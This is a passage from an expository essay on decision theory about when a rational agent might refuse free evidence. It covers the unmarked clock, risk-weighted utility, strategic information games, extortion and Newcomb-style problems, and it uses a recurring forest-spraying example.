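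Ann needs a safeguard that will work even if her judgment fails. Intending to follow a rule isn't enough, because she may already intend to conditionalize. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew the sirens' song would make him jump overboard. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, use his story to explain sophisticated choice. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and accepts that it can't change them by deciding now to be sensible later. Neth assumes that Ann chooses this way.

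For the photographs, the best rule is to spray regardless of what they show. Binding itself to that rule protects the agent if it can't avoid seeing them, but is no better than refusing to look if it can. A rule must also give exactly one instruction for each possible case. Ahmed and Salow give the example of a rule to buy a car if it is Japanese but not if it has four-wheel drive. The rule gives contradictory instructions for a Toyota Land Cruiser, which meets both conditions, and no instruction for a Citroën 2CV. A manipulator may be able to show the agent something that the agent's rule doesn't cover.

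### The unmarked clock

Ahmed and Salow also describe a case, adapted from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which an agent that conditionalizes, and knows that it will, should refuse free news. An unmarked clock has a single hand, which is equally likely to point in any of 60 directions, which we can number from 0 to 59. A glance shows the hand's position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, the agent learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. If it is at 52, the agent learns that it is at 51, 52 or 53.

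This breaks Good's assumption that exactly one of the things the agent might learn is true in each situation, because the possible pieces of evidence overlap. When the hand is at 52, for example, it is both between 51 and 53 and between 52 and 54.

The agent can buy either of two bets for 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the hand is at an odd number, and the other pays a dollar if it is at an even number. Without looking, the agent expects to lose 10 cents on either, so it buys neither.

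Suppose the agent looks when the hand is at 53. Two of the three remaining positions are even, so it is now two thirds sure that the number is even. The even bet has an expected profit of 66.7 − 60 = 6.7 cents, and the odd bet has an expected loss of 26.7 cents. The agent buys the even bet and loses 60 cents, because 53 is odd. It buys the losing bet wherever the hand is, because the neighbors of an odd number are even and vice versa. The agent can foresee this, so it should pay up to 60 cents not to look before betting.

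Pettigrew points out that two ways of calculating the value of information, which agree under Good's assumptions, give different results here. The first averages the agent's later expectations. Whatever the agent sees when it looks, it will then expect to gain 6.7 cents, so this method makes looking seem worthwhile. The second averages what the agent will actually receive, and by this method looking costs 60 cents. Pettigrew prefers the second because the agent knows beforehand that it will lose.

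One objection is that people can always tell what their evidence is. An agent that knew it had learned "52, 53 or 54" could work out that the hand was at 53, since no other position gives that evidence. Ahmed and Salow reply that nobody could read an unmarked clock so exactly. When the hand is at 53, the agent can't rule out that it is at 52, where its evidence would have been different. They leave the dispute open and argue only that "look before you leap" isn't a platitude if it depends on a contested theory of perception.

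Someone might also ask how an agent can act on evidence without knowing what that evidence is. Ahmed and Salow answer with an ancient story about a dog that reaches a place where three paths meet, smells that its quarry took neither of the first two, and runs down the third. The dog acts rationally on its belief without having any beliefs about its beliefs. They also give a version of their example in which the agent does know what it will prefer. The agent gets a slightly longer look when the number is odd, enough to see the exact position, but can't tell that the look was longer. It will then buy the odd bet every time, with an even chance of winning 40 cents or losing 60, so it still expects to lose 10 cents by looking.

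A third objection is to the probabilities. A glance at 53 might make the agent 80% sure of 53 and only 10% sure of each neighbor, in which case it would buy the bet on odd and win. Ahmed and Salow grant this, but their problem returns at some price whenever each neighbor keeps more than a 25% probability. They imagine someone who repeatedly guesses the position, is right one time in three, and is never wrong by more than one step. Such eyesight seems possible.

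### Evidence that leaves everything uncertain

The 80% glance isn't an ordinary case of conditionalization, because the agent doesn't simply rule out some positions and scale up the rest. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If experience directly changes the probabilities of X and not-X, the new probability of any other statement Y is

new P(Y) = P(Y given X) × new P(X) + P(Y given not-X) × new P(not-X).

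*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) uses this rule to extend Good's theorem and shows that the original theorem is a special case. Skyrms credits the extension to Graves.

For example, suppose the leaves are yellow in 80% of blighted forests and 20% of healthy ones. A clear view of them would be worth 3.2 trees, the same as a report with 80% accuracy. At dusk, the agent gets only a glimpse. It expects a 60% chance that the glimpse will lower its probability of yellow leaves from 38% to 10%, and a 40% chance that it will raise it to 80%. By Jeffrey's rule, its probability of blight will then be 15% or 52%. It will spray only in the second case, so the glimpse is worth 1.5 trees.

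As we saw, the agent must trust the shift. Ahmed and Salow object that the unmarked clock can produce shifts that the agent shouldn't trust, even though looking at a clock seems a good way to learn something.

Pettigrew describes a result of the economist John Geanakoplos that relaxes the assumption of separate cells. Free evidence is never harmful if it meets three conditions. It must be true, the agent must also learn that it has learned it, and for any two possible pieces of evidence, either they exclude each other or one implies the other. Suppose a walk through a healthy forest proves it healthy, while a walk through a blighted one leaves the agent as unsure as before, and the agent doesn't notice that its uncertainty is a sign of blight. The two possible pieces of evidence overlap but meet the conditions, and the walk is worth the full seven trees.

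The conditions fail for the clock, but looking at it isn't always a mistake. As Pettigrew notes, an agent that wanted to bet on which half of the dial the hand was in should look first. He also reports a condition from Kevin Dorst and colleagues that is necessary and sufficient for free evidence to be harmless in every decision. The condition is that, for any quantity, if the agent supposes only that it will later expect at least a certain amount, it must now expect at least that amount. The profit on the even bet fails this condition, because the agent will later expect a profit of at least six cents only when the hand is at an odd number, and then the bet loses 60 cents. Ann fails the same test for the large bet.

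Miriam Schoenfield's work suggests a solution. When possible pieces of evidence overlap, the updating plan with the highest expected utility is to conditionalize on having *received* the evidence, instead of on the evidence itself. At 53, this would make the agent certain of 53. Pettigrew describes a continuing debate about whether anyone could carry out such a plan, since it seems to require agents to know what their evidence is, which the example rules out.

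### Agents that don't maximize expected utility

An agent may also refuse free news because it follows a different theory of choice. Some philosophers think a rational agent need not have an exact probability for everything, and they represent its beliefs by a set of probability functions. In Bradley and Steele's example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. Someone flips a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

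Black has a probability of exactly 1/2, so the bet has an expected value of 1. If the agent learns which urn the coin picked, the probability of black widens to the whole range from 0 to 1, because that urn may hold any number of black marbles. Philosophers call this dilation. The bet's expected value then ranges from −1 to 3. An agent that judges each option by its lowest expected value would refuse the bet whichever urn was picked, and end up with nothing. It should therefore pay any amount less than 1 to avoid being told. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, likewise argue that such agents can do better by ignoring relevant information, because this avoids dilation.

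Risk-weighted utility gives a different reason. An agent that uses it starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Using the probability itself gives ordinary expected utility, while squaring it makes the agent cautious. Suppose a cautious forest agent must decide whether to spray, and can first hear a free report that is 80% accurate.

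| Plan | Surviving trees | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| Spray without the report | 90 (70%), 80 (30%) | 80 + 0.70² × 10 = 84.9 |
| Hear the report, then choose | 100 (56%), 90 (14%), 80 (24%), 40 (6%) | 40 + 0.94² × 40 + 0.70² × 10 + 0.56² × 10 = 83.4 |

After a report of health, the agent would prefer not to spray, valuing that choice at 88.9 against 88.2 for spraying. But before the report, it sees that this choice brings a 6% risk of keeping only 40 trees, and it would rather spray regardless of the report. It would give up about 1.5 trees to avoid a report that the original agent would give up 3.2 trees to get.

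The third group of cases arises only when there are infinitely many possibilities. On the usual view, the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Some theorists require this only for finite lists. Suppose someone picks two positive whole numbers, and the agent thinks no number more likely than any other, so each has probability zero. By symmetry, it thinks there is an even chance that the second number is larger. But it can foresee that learning the first number will make it certain that the second is larger, because only finitely many numbers are no larger than the first, whatever the first is. The agent would then pay 90 cents for a bet that returns one dollar if the second number is larger, though it now values that bet at 50 cents. So it should refuse to hear the first number. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy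 Seidenfeld studied agents of this kind.

### Does refusing free news refute a theory?

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld wrote in 2008 that standard Bayesian theory with a single, countably additive probability function was the only theory they knew of that never allows an agent to pay to avoid free data. They left open whether a theory of rational choice must meet this requirement. Others have used it to object to theories that don't. Peter Wakker, for example, argued in 1988 that violating the standard theory's independence axiom is irrational because it leads agents to reject free information. The axiom implies that if two options have the same outcome in some event, that outcome shouldn't affect which one the agent prefers.

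Bradley and Steele give the objection some weight. They find three claims individually plausible but jointly inconsistent: that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, that imprecise beliefs can be rational, and that every plausible decision theory for imprecise beliefs permits such payments. They favor a rule that excludes an option only if another has higher expected utility under every probability function in the agent's set. They prove that this rule sometimes permits paying to avoid free evidence but never requires it. Someone who thinks such a payment is always irrational will still object to a rule that permits it.

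They also treat the agent as a committee to explain how imprecision causes the problem. One member is sure that all the black marbles are in the first urn, and another that they are all in the second. Each would want to learn which urn the coin picked if they could then decide alone. But the members know that the committee will disagree after the news and may turn down the bet, so they may prefer to decide now.

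Defenders of risk-weighted utility can reply that the standard theory is also hard to accept. Maurice Allais devised the best-known example. Many people prefer a guaranteed million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No expected utility maximizer can have both preferences, although neither seems foolish.

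Ahmed and Salow describe several replies to the charge that such people waste money when they pay to avoid news. One reply is that these people may never meet anyone who can exploit them. Another is that they aren't giving up a better result they could have had for free, because they know they would have chosen differently after the news. A third is that evidence can move an agent further from the truth as well as closer to it. Whether the likely benefit justifies that risk depends on how much an agent should dislike risk, which is the point in dispute. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak argues, against two critics, that agents who maximize risk-weighted utility are rational.

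Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* that if Buchak's kind of risk avoidance is rational, then avoiding evidence can be commendable even from the standpoint of inquiry. Their argument would rule out the compromise of calling the refusal of evidence sensible in practice but a failing in someone who wants to know the truth.

Neth replies to the objection more directly, arguing that expected utility maximizers with exact probabilities should also refuse free news if they doubt how they will use it. Such refusals alone therefore can't refute a rival theory. This seems right, but critics can still raise a narrower objection by asking why a correct theory would give an agent reason to fear following it. Ann refuses to watch the coin only because she fears making a mistake by her own standards. The cautious forest agent, however, refuses the report even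 though it is certain that it will follow its theory perfectly.

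## When others act on what the agent knows

An agent that reasons perfectly, and is certain that it does, can still lose by receiving true news if other people know it has the news, because they choose differently when they face an informed agent. The source of the news may be honest, unlike the sources we considered earlier, which want to influence the agent.

Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* presents a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which this happens. We can retell it as a story about planting, with the payoffs multiplied by ten to give whole trees. The agent can plant either a plot it shares with a neighbor or one of its own two fields. One of those fields is fertile and the other is barren, and each is equally likely to be the fertile one. The neighbor can help or stay home. The two choose at the same time, and each wants as many trees as possible for itself.

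| Agent plants | Neighbor helps | Neighbor stays home |
|---|---|---|
| Shared plot | Agent 20, neighbor 20 | Agent 2, neighbor 10 |
| Fertile field | Agent 30, neighbor 0 | Agent 3, neighbor 10 |
| Barren field | Agent 0, neighbor 0 | Agent 0, neighbor 10 |

If the agent doesn't know which field is fertile, picking one at random gives it 15 trees on average when the neighbor helps and 1.5 when the neighbor stays home. The shared plot gives it 20 and 2 in the same two cases, so it plants the shared plot whatever it expects the neighbor to do. The neighbor can work this out and therefore helps, and both get 20 trees.

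Now suppose the agent reads a soil survey that shows which field is fertile, and the neighbor knows this. The fertile field is the agent's best choice whether or not the neighbor helps. The neighbor would get nothing by helping, so it stays home, and the agent ends up with three trees, 17 fewer than if it hadn't read the survey. Osborne's game has one adjustable payoff, but whatever its value, the informed player gets at most three quarters of what it would have got uninformed.

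If the neighbor's choice had stayed the same, the survey would have gained the agent 10 trees with the neighbor's help or one without it. The loss comes entirely from the neighbor's reaction. Good's theorem assumes that obtaining a report doesn't affect the state, but from the agent's point of view the neighbor's choice is part of the state.

The agent can't avoid the loss by promising to ignore the survey. If the neighbor believed the promise and helped, the agent would gain 10 trees by breaking it, and the neighbor knows that. The agent would avoid the loss if it could bind itself to plant the shared plot. Staying ignorant has the same effect, because an agent that can't tell the fields apart isn't tempted to plant either.

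### Secret and public knowledge

If the agent read the survey without the neighbor suspecting, the neighbor would still help and the agent would get 30 trees. So the survey is worth 10 trees to the agent if it reads it secretly, and minus 17 if the neighbor knows.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects to the usual way of showing that information hurts, which is to compare two separate games. He proves that if both situations are parts of one larger game, and only one player's information improves, that player can't be worse off in equilibrium, where nobody would gain by changing only their own choice. In our example, a hidden coin toss could decide whether the agent receives the survey. The neighbor would then have to act the same way in both cases, and the agent would do better with the survey whatever the neighbor did. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information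 and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, take Neyman's point to be that a player may prefer not to receive information because the others would know about it.

But the agent can't easily rely on secrecy. The neighbor stays home if it thinks the agent is more than 50% likely to have read the survey. If the agent can read the survey for free and unobserved, it gains by doing so whatever the neighbor does. A neighbor who realizes this will assume the agent has read it and stay home. An agent that left the survey unread would then get two trees instead of three. Refusing the news helps only if the neighbor can see the refusal, so the agent should pay up to 17 trees to be able to burn the survey in front of the neighbor.

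Wheeler also discusses the market for used cars, which the economist George Akerlof analyzed in 1970. Suppose a good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to the dealer, a bad car is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $2,000 to the dealer, and the two are equally common. If neither side can tell them apart, they can trade at $6,000, and the dealer gains $1,000 on average. If the buyer knows that the dealer can tell, the buyer won't pay more than $7,000, and at that price the dealer keeps the good cars. Only bad cars sell, for perhaps $3,000, so the dealer's average gain falls to $500. A dealer who could tell without the buyer knowing would sell the bad cars at $6,000, keep the good ones and gain $2,000 on average. Dealers have restored trust with certificates and warranties, and Wheeler points out that making dealers as ignorant as their customers would also work.

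A player who knows more about the stakes can also earn less because it is less sure what its rival will do. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) shows this for global games, in which players act on separate and possibly imperfect information about the stakes.

### Enemies and partners

This danger disappears in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Extra information never hurts the player who receives it in such a game, even if the opponent knows about it. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) points out that the player's ability to ignore the information isn't enough to prove this, because the opponent may still react. But each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result against anything the opponent does, and a good opponent can hold the player to exactly that result. The player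 can still use that strategy after receiving the information, so no reaction can push the result lower.

Suppose a thief will raid one of two groves and the agent can guard only one. One grove has 30 trees and the other has 10. The thief takes every tree in the grove it raids unless the agent is guarding that grove.

| Who knows which grove is larger | Trees the agent expects to lose |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
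| Only the agent | 5 |
| Only the thief | 15 |
| Both | 7.5 |

If only the agent knows which grove is larger, it guards that grove every time. The thief may know that the agent does this but can't tell which grove to avoid. If both know which grove is larger, the agent guards it three quarters of the time and the thief raids it one quarter of the time.

A public announcement would therefore save the agent 2.5 trees here, but it could hurt the agent in a different zero-sum game. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) extends a theorem by Marcin Pęski that gives the exact condition under which a change in who knows what is better for a player in every such game. When the players' signals have independent errors, the player must be at least as well informed as before, in Blackwell's sense, and the opponent no better informed. An announcement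 to both players fails this condition because it also informs the opponent.

More information also does no harm at the other extreme, when players want the same thing. According to *Positive value of information in games*, it benefits all the players when a game has a unique Pareto payoff profile, meaning that one outcome is best for everyone at once. An example is two agents whose objectives both count the trees in the same forest. Osborne's game falls between these extremes, because the agent wants the neighbor's help but would also gain by exploiting it.

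Outside these special cases, more information can hurt a player in almost any game. *Value of information in noncooperative games* proves that a slight change to nearly any game can give a player more information and a worse result, unless we restrict which changes are allowed.

### News that arrives before the insurance

Public news can hurt everyone who hears it. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel describe a card game, taken from Bassan and colleagues, in which one player guesses aloud whether a card is red or black, and then a second player guesses. If they name the same color, each gets $2. Otherwise, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. If neither has seen the card, the second player always names the other color, and each expects $3. If both have seen it, both name the true color and get $2, so each would pay up to $1 to keep the card face down.

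Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, found a similar loss in ordinary markets. Suppose exactly one of two farmers will lose a harvest of 100, each is equally likely to be the one, and each farmer's utility is the square root of what they end up with. If they agree beforehand to split the surviving harvest, each gets 50, for a utility of 7.07. If someone announces the loser before they sign, the other farmer has no reason to share. Before the announcement, each farmer therefore has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, which is an expected utility of 5.

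The total harvest is 100 in both cases, so the only loss from the news is the chance to insure. Each farmer would give up as much as 25 of their 50 units to delay the news until they had signed, because the square root of the remaining 25 is 5, which is their expected utility without insurance. A farmer whose utility was the size of their harvest would give up nothing, since the average is 50 either way. This kind of harm can therefore affect the square-root agent but not the original forest agent, which counts trees.

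Secrecy matters here too. A farmer who secretly knew whose harvest would fail would sign only if it was their own, and would expect a utility of 8.54. If the other farmer knew about this advantage, any willingness to sign would reveal whose harvest would fail, and both would again expect 5.

In Hirshleifer's example, identical people trade claims to next year's corn but can't store corn or grow more. Each person has a 60% chance of harvesting 200 units and will otherwise harvest 80. If only one person learns the size of the harvest in advance, they can trade on the news and raise their expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21, or to 10.88 by speculating before it becomes public. If everyone learns it at once, prices change immediately, everyone keeps their own corn, and expected utility stays at 9.54. Each person would therefore pay for the forecast even though the community gains nothing from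 it.

Hirshleifer recognizes two limits to the harm from public news. People lose nothing if they have made the trades they want before the news arrives, which he thinks is the more realistic assumption. News can also improve production. If the unlucky farmer could use an early announcement to replant and harvest more than about 17 units, both farmers would expect more than 7.07 even without insurance. *The Two Faces of Information* models this conflict in a whole economy. Public information helps people prepare for shocks on their own but makes it harder to share risks through markets. When the second effect outweighs the first, even free and precise information is undesirable.

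### Being out of reach

Ignorance can also protect an agent from threats. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) observes that a threat works only if it reaches its target, so someone who visibly cannot be reached may deter threats. His example is from Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Angelo has condemned a man to death and has no reason to torture him as well. When the man's sister comes to plead for him, Angelo threatens to torture her brother unless she submits to a dishonorable bargain. He could not have made this threat if she had never come forward.

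Suppose an extortionist threatens to burn down the agent's forest unless it hands over 30 trees' worth of timber. The extortionist gains nothing from a fire and would risk arrest, which it considers as bad as losing 10 trees. But it can hire an arsonist who will start the fire automatically unless the agent pays. An agent that expects 87 trees to survive and reads the demand will pay and keep 57. If the extortionist knows that the agent reads nothing, it expects hiring the arsonist to bring only the risk of arrest, so it doesn't hire one, and the agent keeps 87.

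Being out of reach deters the extortionist only if it knows that its message won't get through. If it thinks the agent will read the demand with probability u, it expects to gain 30u − 10(1 − u), which is positive when u is above one quarter. So if the extortionist doesn't realize that the agent is out of reach, the agent can lose the whole forest. Schelling makes the same point about soldiers facing a riot, who should avoid eye contact and not react to jeers, so that the crowd can see that its threats aren't getting through.

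The agent must also cut itself off from messages before the extortionist commits to the threat. If the arsonist already has orders to burn the forest unless the demand is met, leaving the demand unopened only ensures that the forest burns.

An agent that refuses all messages also loses useful ones. If a free and perfect report on blight would arrive in the same mail, an agent that reads everything expects 94 trees without an extortionist and 64 with one. An agent that visibly reads nothing expects 87 in both cases. The agent should therefore refuse all messages only if the chance of extortion is above 7/30, or about 23%.

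An agent that is out of reach may also miss what Schelling calls a warning, in which someone truthfully describes what they would want to do anyway. Suppose a neighbor plans to gain five trees by clearing some land with a fire that will spread to the forest. The agent can give the neighbor six trees to call off the fire, but only if it hears about the plan. Otherwise it loses the forest, because the neighbor benefits from the fire whether or not the agent knows about it.

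Poulsen and Roos (2010), in *Do people make strategic commitments?*, used a bargaining game to test whether people choose this kind of ignorance. One player makes a demand and the other responds. In games of this kind, both players get what they ask for if their demands fit within a fixed sum, and otherwise neither gets anything. A responder who sees a demand for nearly everything does best to accept the remainder, so the first player can safely make such a demand. A responder who has visibly committed not to look can't be pressured in this way. Subjects learned to make that commitment, but only after a substantial time.

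### Refusing to listen or refusing to pay

The agent could instead read all its mail but make itself unable to pay. Schelling mentions that English law once treated buying off pirates on the coast as a serious offense, and suggests that a potential victim of extortion might have their assets legally impounded. The table compares the three policies, assuming that an extortionist who doesn't know the agent's policy expects it to read the demand and pay.

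| Agent's policy | No extortionist | Extortionist knows the policy | Extortionist doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything and pay | 94 | 64 | 64 |
| Read nothing | 87 | 87 | 0 |
| Read everything but be unable to pay | 94 | 94 | 0 |

Being unable to pay is at least as good as reading nothing in every column, since it deters the same threat and lets the agent use the report on blight. Both work less well if the extortionist misunderstands the situation. When an extortionist is certain to appear, being unable to pay is better than paying only if the chance of a misunderstanding is below 32%.

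The harder problem is making the commitment real. An agent that wants as many trees as possible would rather pay 30 than lose them all, so announcing that it won't pay would convince nobody. It could sign its timber over to a trustee with orders never to release any, but Schelling warns that contracts with third parties often just shift the negotiation to the third party, whom the other side can then pressure. The agent would also be unable to make useful payments, such as the six trees that would have stopped the neighbor's fire. Reading nothing may be easier to arrange and to demonstrate. The agent could, for example, move somewhere without mail.

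The agent might also have an intermediary open its mail, pass on reports about blight and destroy any demands. If the extortionist knew about this arrangement and couldn't get around it, the agent would again expect 94 trees. But the intermediary would have to distinguish threats from warnings, and an extortionist could disguise a threat as a warning. All these defenses depend on showing the extortionist what the agent will do, unless the extortionist can already predict it accurately.

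## When the agent's choice is itself evidence

The neighbor and the extortionist reacted to what they knew about the agent. Someone who can predict the agent accurately can act before the agent chooses. The agent's choice is then evidence about what the predictor has already done, even though the choice can't change it.

Good's theorem assumes that the agent's act provides no evidence about the state, a condition that *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) calls act-state independence. If this condition fails, we need to decide which probabilities the agent should use.

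### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

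| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let K1, K2 and so on be the possible states of everything your act can't influence, which here means the contents of the opaque box. Evidential decision theory rates an act A by

P(K1 given A) × U(A in K1) + P(K2 given A) × U(A in K2) + …

while causal decision theory rates it by

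P(K1) × U(A in K1) + P(K2) × U(A in K2) + …

For an evidential agent, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so it takes one box. A causal agent uses the same probability p of a full box for both acts. It values one box at $1,000,000p and both boxes at $1,000 more, so it takes both.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarises the evidential theory as choosing the action with the best news value. The philosopher David Lewis objected in 1981 that this was an irrational policy of managing the news, and that the theory "commends the ostrich as rational".

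Gallow (2021), in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, illustrates the objection with two boxes that always contain the same amount of money. A reliable predictor has put $100 in each if she predicted that you would take the left one, and $10 in each if she predicted that you would take the right. An evidential agent prefers the left box, although the right one would give it just as much. According to Gallow, you control how confident you are that the boxes contain $100, but not whether they do. A friend who could see inside both boxes would find no reason for you to prefer either.

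### Paying not to look

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a variant called Optional Newcomb. Before you choose, the experimenters will show you what is in the opaque box unless you pay them $1. The predictor is reliable about both whether you will pay and which boxes you will take. We can work out what an evidential agent does by starting from the end:

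1. If it has seen that the box is full, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents. Taking both boxes gives it $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, so it takes both. If it has seen that the box is empty, it also takes both, for $1,000 instead of nothing.
2. If it hasn't seen the contents, it takes one box, as in the original problem.
3. It can foresee all this before deciding whether to pay. If it lets the experimenters show it the contents, it will take both boxes, so the opaque box is probably empty and it expects $11,000. If it pays, it will take one box and expects $990,000 minus the fee.

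With a 99% accurate predictor, the agent should therefore pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking in the box. Its decision to look is strong evidence that the box is empty, even though looking doesn't empty it. A causal agent would take both boxes whether or not it had looked, so it would pay nothing to look or to avoid looking.

The evidential agent would rather commit itself to taking one box whatever it sees. If it can't, staying ignorant protects it from its own later choice, much as refusing to watch the coin protected Ann. Ann feared she would make a mistake, though, and this agent will follow its theory correctly at every step.

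### Causal agents that avoid news or choices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports a proof by Nielsen that only causal decision theory respects the value of information. However, Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023) explains in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* that causal agents never reject free evidence if looking tells them nothing about the state, but may reject it if looking is itself evidence about the state.

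He adapts an example by Maher, in which a psychologist called Finkelstein has left a coin in a black box. You can bet that it is heads up, gaining 1 if you are right and losing 2 if you are wrong. Before deciding, you may look into a white box. Finkelstein has predicted whether you will look, and he left the coin heads up if he predicted that you would.

Suppose his predictions are 80% reliable (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz uses 60%), you now think heads is 50% likely, and the contents of the white box have no bearing on the bet. If you look, you will become 80% confident of heads and accept the bet, which will then seem worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. But if you are a causal agent, you will use your present 50% to decide whether to look, which makes the bet worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. You won't bet if you don't look, so you should pay up to 0.5 to keep the white box closed.

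Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proposes adding a rule called ratificationism, which forbids an act if, supposing you had chosen it, another act would have a higher causal value. If you suppose that you look, heads is 80% likely and looking is worth 0.4, so the rule permits looking. He proves that, under plausible assumptions, the rule never forbids looking at free evidence. The rule's weakness is that it sometimes forbids every option.

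This happens in the Adversarial Offer, a problem designed to exploit causal agents (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021, *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*). A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted you would not buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate, so whichever box you buy has a 25% chance of containing the $3. On average, you lose $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25.

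A causal agent buys one anyway. Let p1 and p2 be its probabilities that the seller predicted it would buy box 1 or box 2, and p0 its probability that she predicted it would buy neither. Box 1 contains money with probability p0 + p2, and box 2 with probability p0 + p1. These add up to 1 + p0, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of containing money. That box seems worth at least $1.50 to the agent, which leaves a profit of at least $0.50.

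Now suppose the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The agent knows it will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday it treats that purchase like any other future event. It therefore expects to lose $0.25 and pays the $0.20, although it could have kept all its money by refusing both offers. The agent is paying to avoid a choice rather than a fact, but it pays for the same reason as the evidential agent in Optional Newcomb. It expects its later self to choose badly by its present standards.

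A defender of causal theory might reply that a clever buyer would be unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance if she adjusts the amounts, and that she can predict a computer program whose code she knows. If the buyer tosses a coin to choose a box, the seller could watch for the toss and empty both boxes.

Defenders can also point out that evidential agents change their minds over time. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this, but they think the causal agent's change is harder to excuse. In Optional Newcomb, the evidential agent changes its mind after seeing what is in the box. The causal agent changes its mind between Monday and Tuesday even though it learns nothing and loses no influence over the boxes in that time.

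### Paying to spoil a warning light

In both Optional Newcomb and the Adversarial Offer, the payment prevents a later choice, but Isaacs and Levinstein's main example, Torture, has no later choice.

John's captors have tossed a fair coin in private. They will torture him if it landed tails and free him if it landed heads. Before that, they keep him in a cell for two rounds. In each round a light flashes, red for tails or green for heads, and it is right 90% of the time. When John sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round, whatever the coin showed. His captors erase his memory after the first decision. He is certain that he will always decide the same way when he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

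If John doesn't pay, the light is 90% reliable in both rounds, so he is 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he pays, he may be in the second round and seeing red only because he paid in the first. There are then two possible histories:

- Both lights are red. The second adds no information, so torture is 90% likely.
- The first light was green and the second is red. Both were working normally and they cancel each other out, so torture is 50% likely.

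His confidence if he pays is therefore between 50% and 90%. Paying is better news than not paying, so an evidential agent that cares much more about torture than about a dollar or two will pay. But the coin has already landed, so John has only bought a less informative light.

The calculation depends on what John should infer from seeing red *now*, when he doesn't know what time it is. Some philosophers accept the Relevance Limiting Thesis, under which seeing red now should change his beliefs about the coin only as much as learning that he sees red at least once. Whether or not he pays, the probability of at least one red light is 59%, and the probability of tails and at least one red light is 49.5%. Torture is then about 84% likely either way, so John has no reason to pay.

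Isaacs and Levinstein reply that most philosophers reject the thesis. They also change the example so that it doesn't matter whether the thesis is true. A second coin determines whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the other way round. In this version John never has the same experience twice, so the main theories of self-location agree about what he should infer.

Suppose he sees a dim red light, which is equally likely to come from either round. If he pays whenever he sees red, the second light is red 99% of the time after tails and 19% of the time after heads, because a red light in the first round is then always followed by another. Averaging these with the 90% and 10% for the first round gives the second row of the table.

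| | Dim light is red after tails | Dim light is red after heads | Probability of torture after dim red |
|---|---|---|---|
| John doesn't pay | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| John pays | 94.5% | 14.5% | 86.7% |

We can put the forest agent with the broken sprayer in John's position, with a 30% starting probability of blight and a light that warns of blight instead of torture. After a warning, an evidential agent considers blight 79% likely if it doesn't pay and 74% likely if it does, so it expects 3.5 more surviving trees if it pays, before subtracting the payment. It would pay even if each payment took one tree, though this lowers the number of trees it could expect at the outset from 82 to 81.2. An agent that would pay nothing to learn about a forest it can't affect may therefore pay to make a warning about that forest less reliable.

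Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to someone with migraines who receives accurate warnings the day before each attack. It would be foolish to pay for extra false warnings so that each warning was less worrying. An evidential agent wouldn't buy false warnings for the future, because they wouldn't change the risk of a migraine. But once a warning had arrived, it would be glad to learn that it had already bought some false ones. John pays now to have evidence that he paid before.

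The usual defenses of evidential theory don't help much. Ellery Eells argued that an agent can notice its own inclination before it acts, and that this "tickle" already contains whatever evidence the act would give about a prediction. But John's case depends on whether he actually paid, not on whether he felt inclined to. Ratificationism would plausibly change the verdict, but Isaacs and Levinstein reject it because it can forbid every option. They suggest replacing John's two rounds with twins who are sure to make the same choice, for readers who think memory loss is itself irrational.

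### A true message that makes the agent pay

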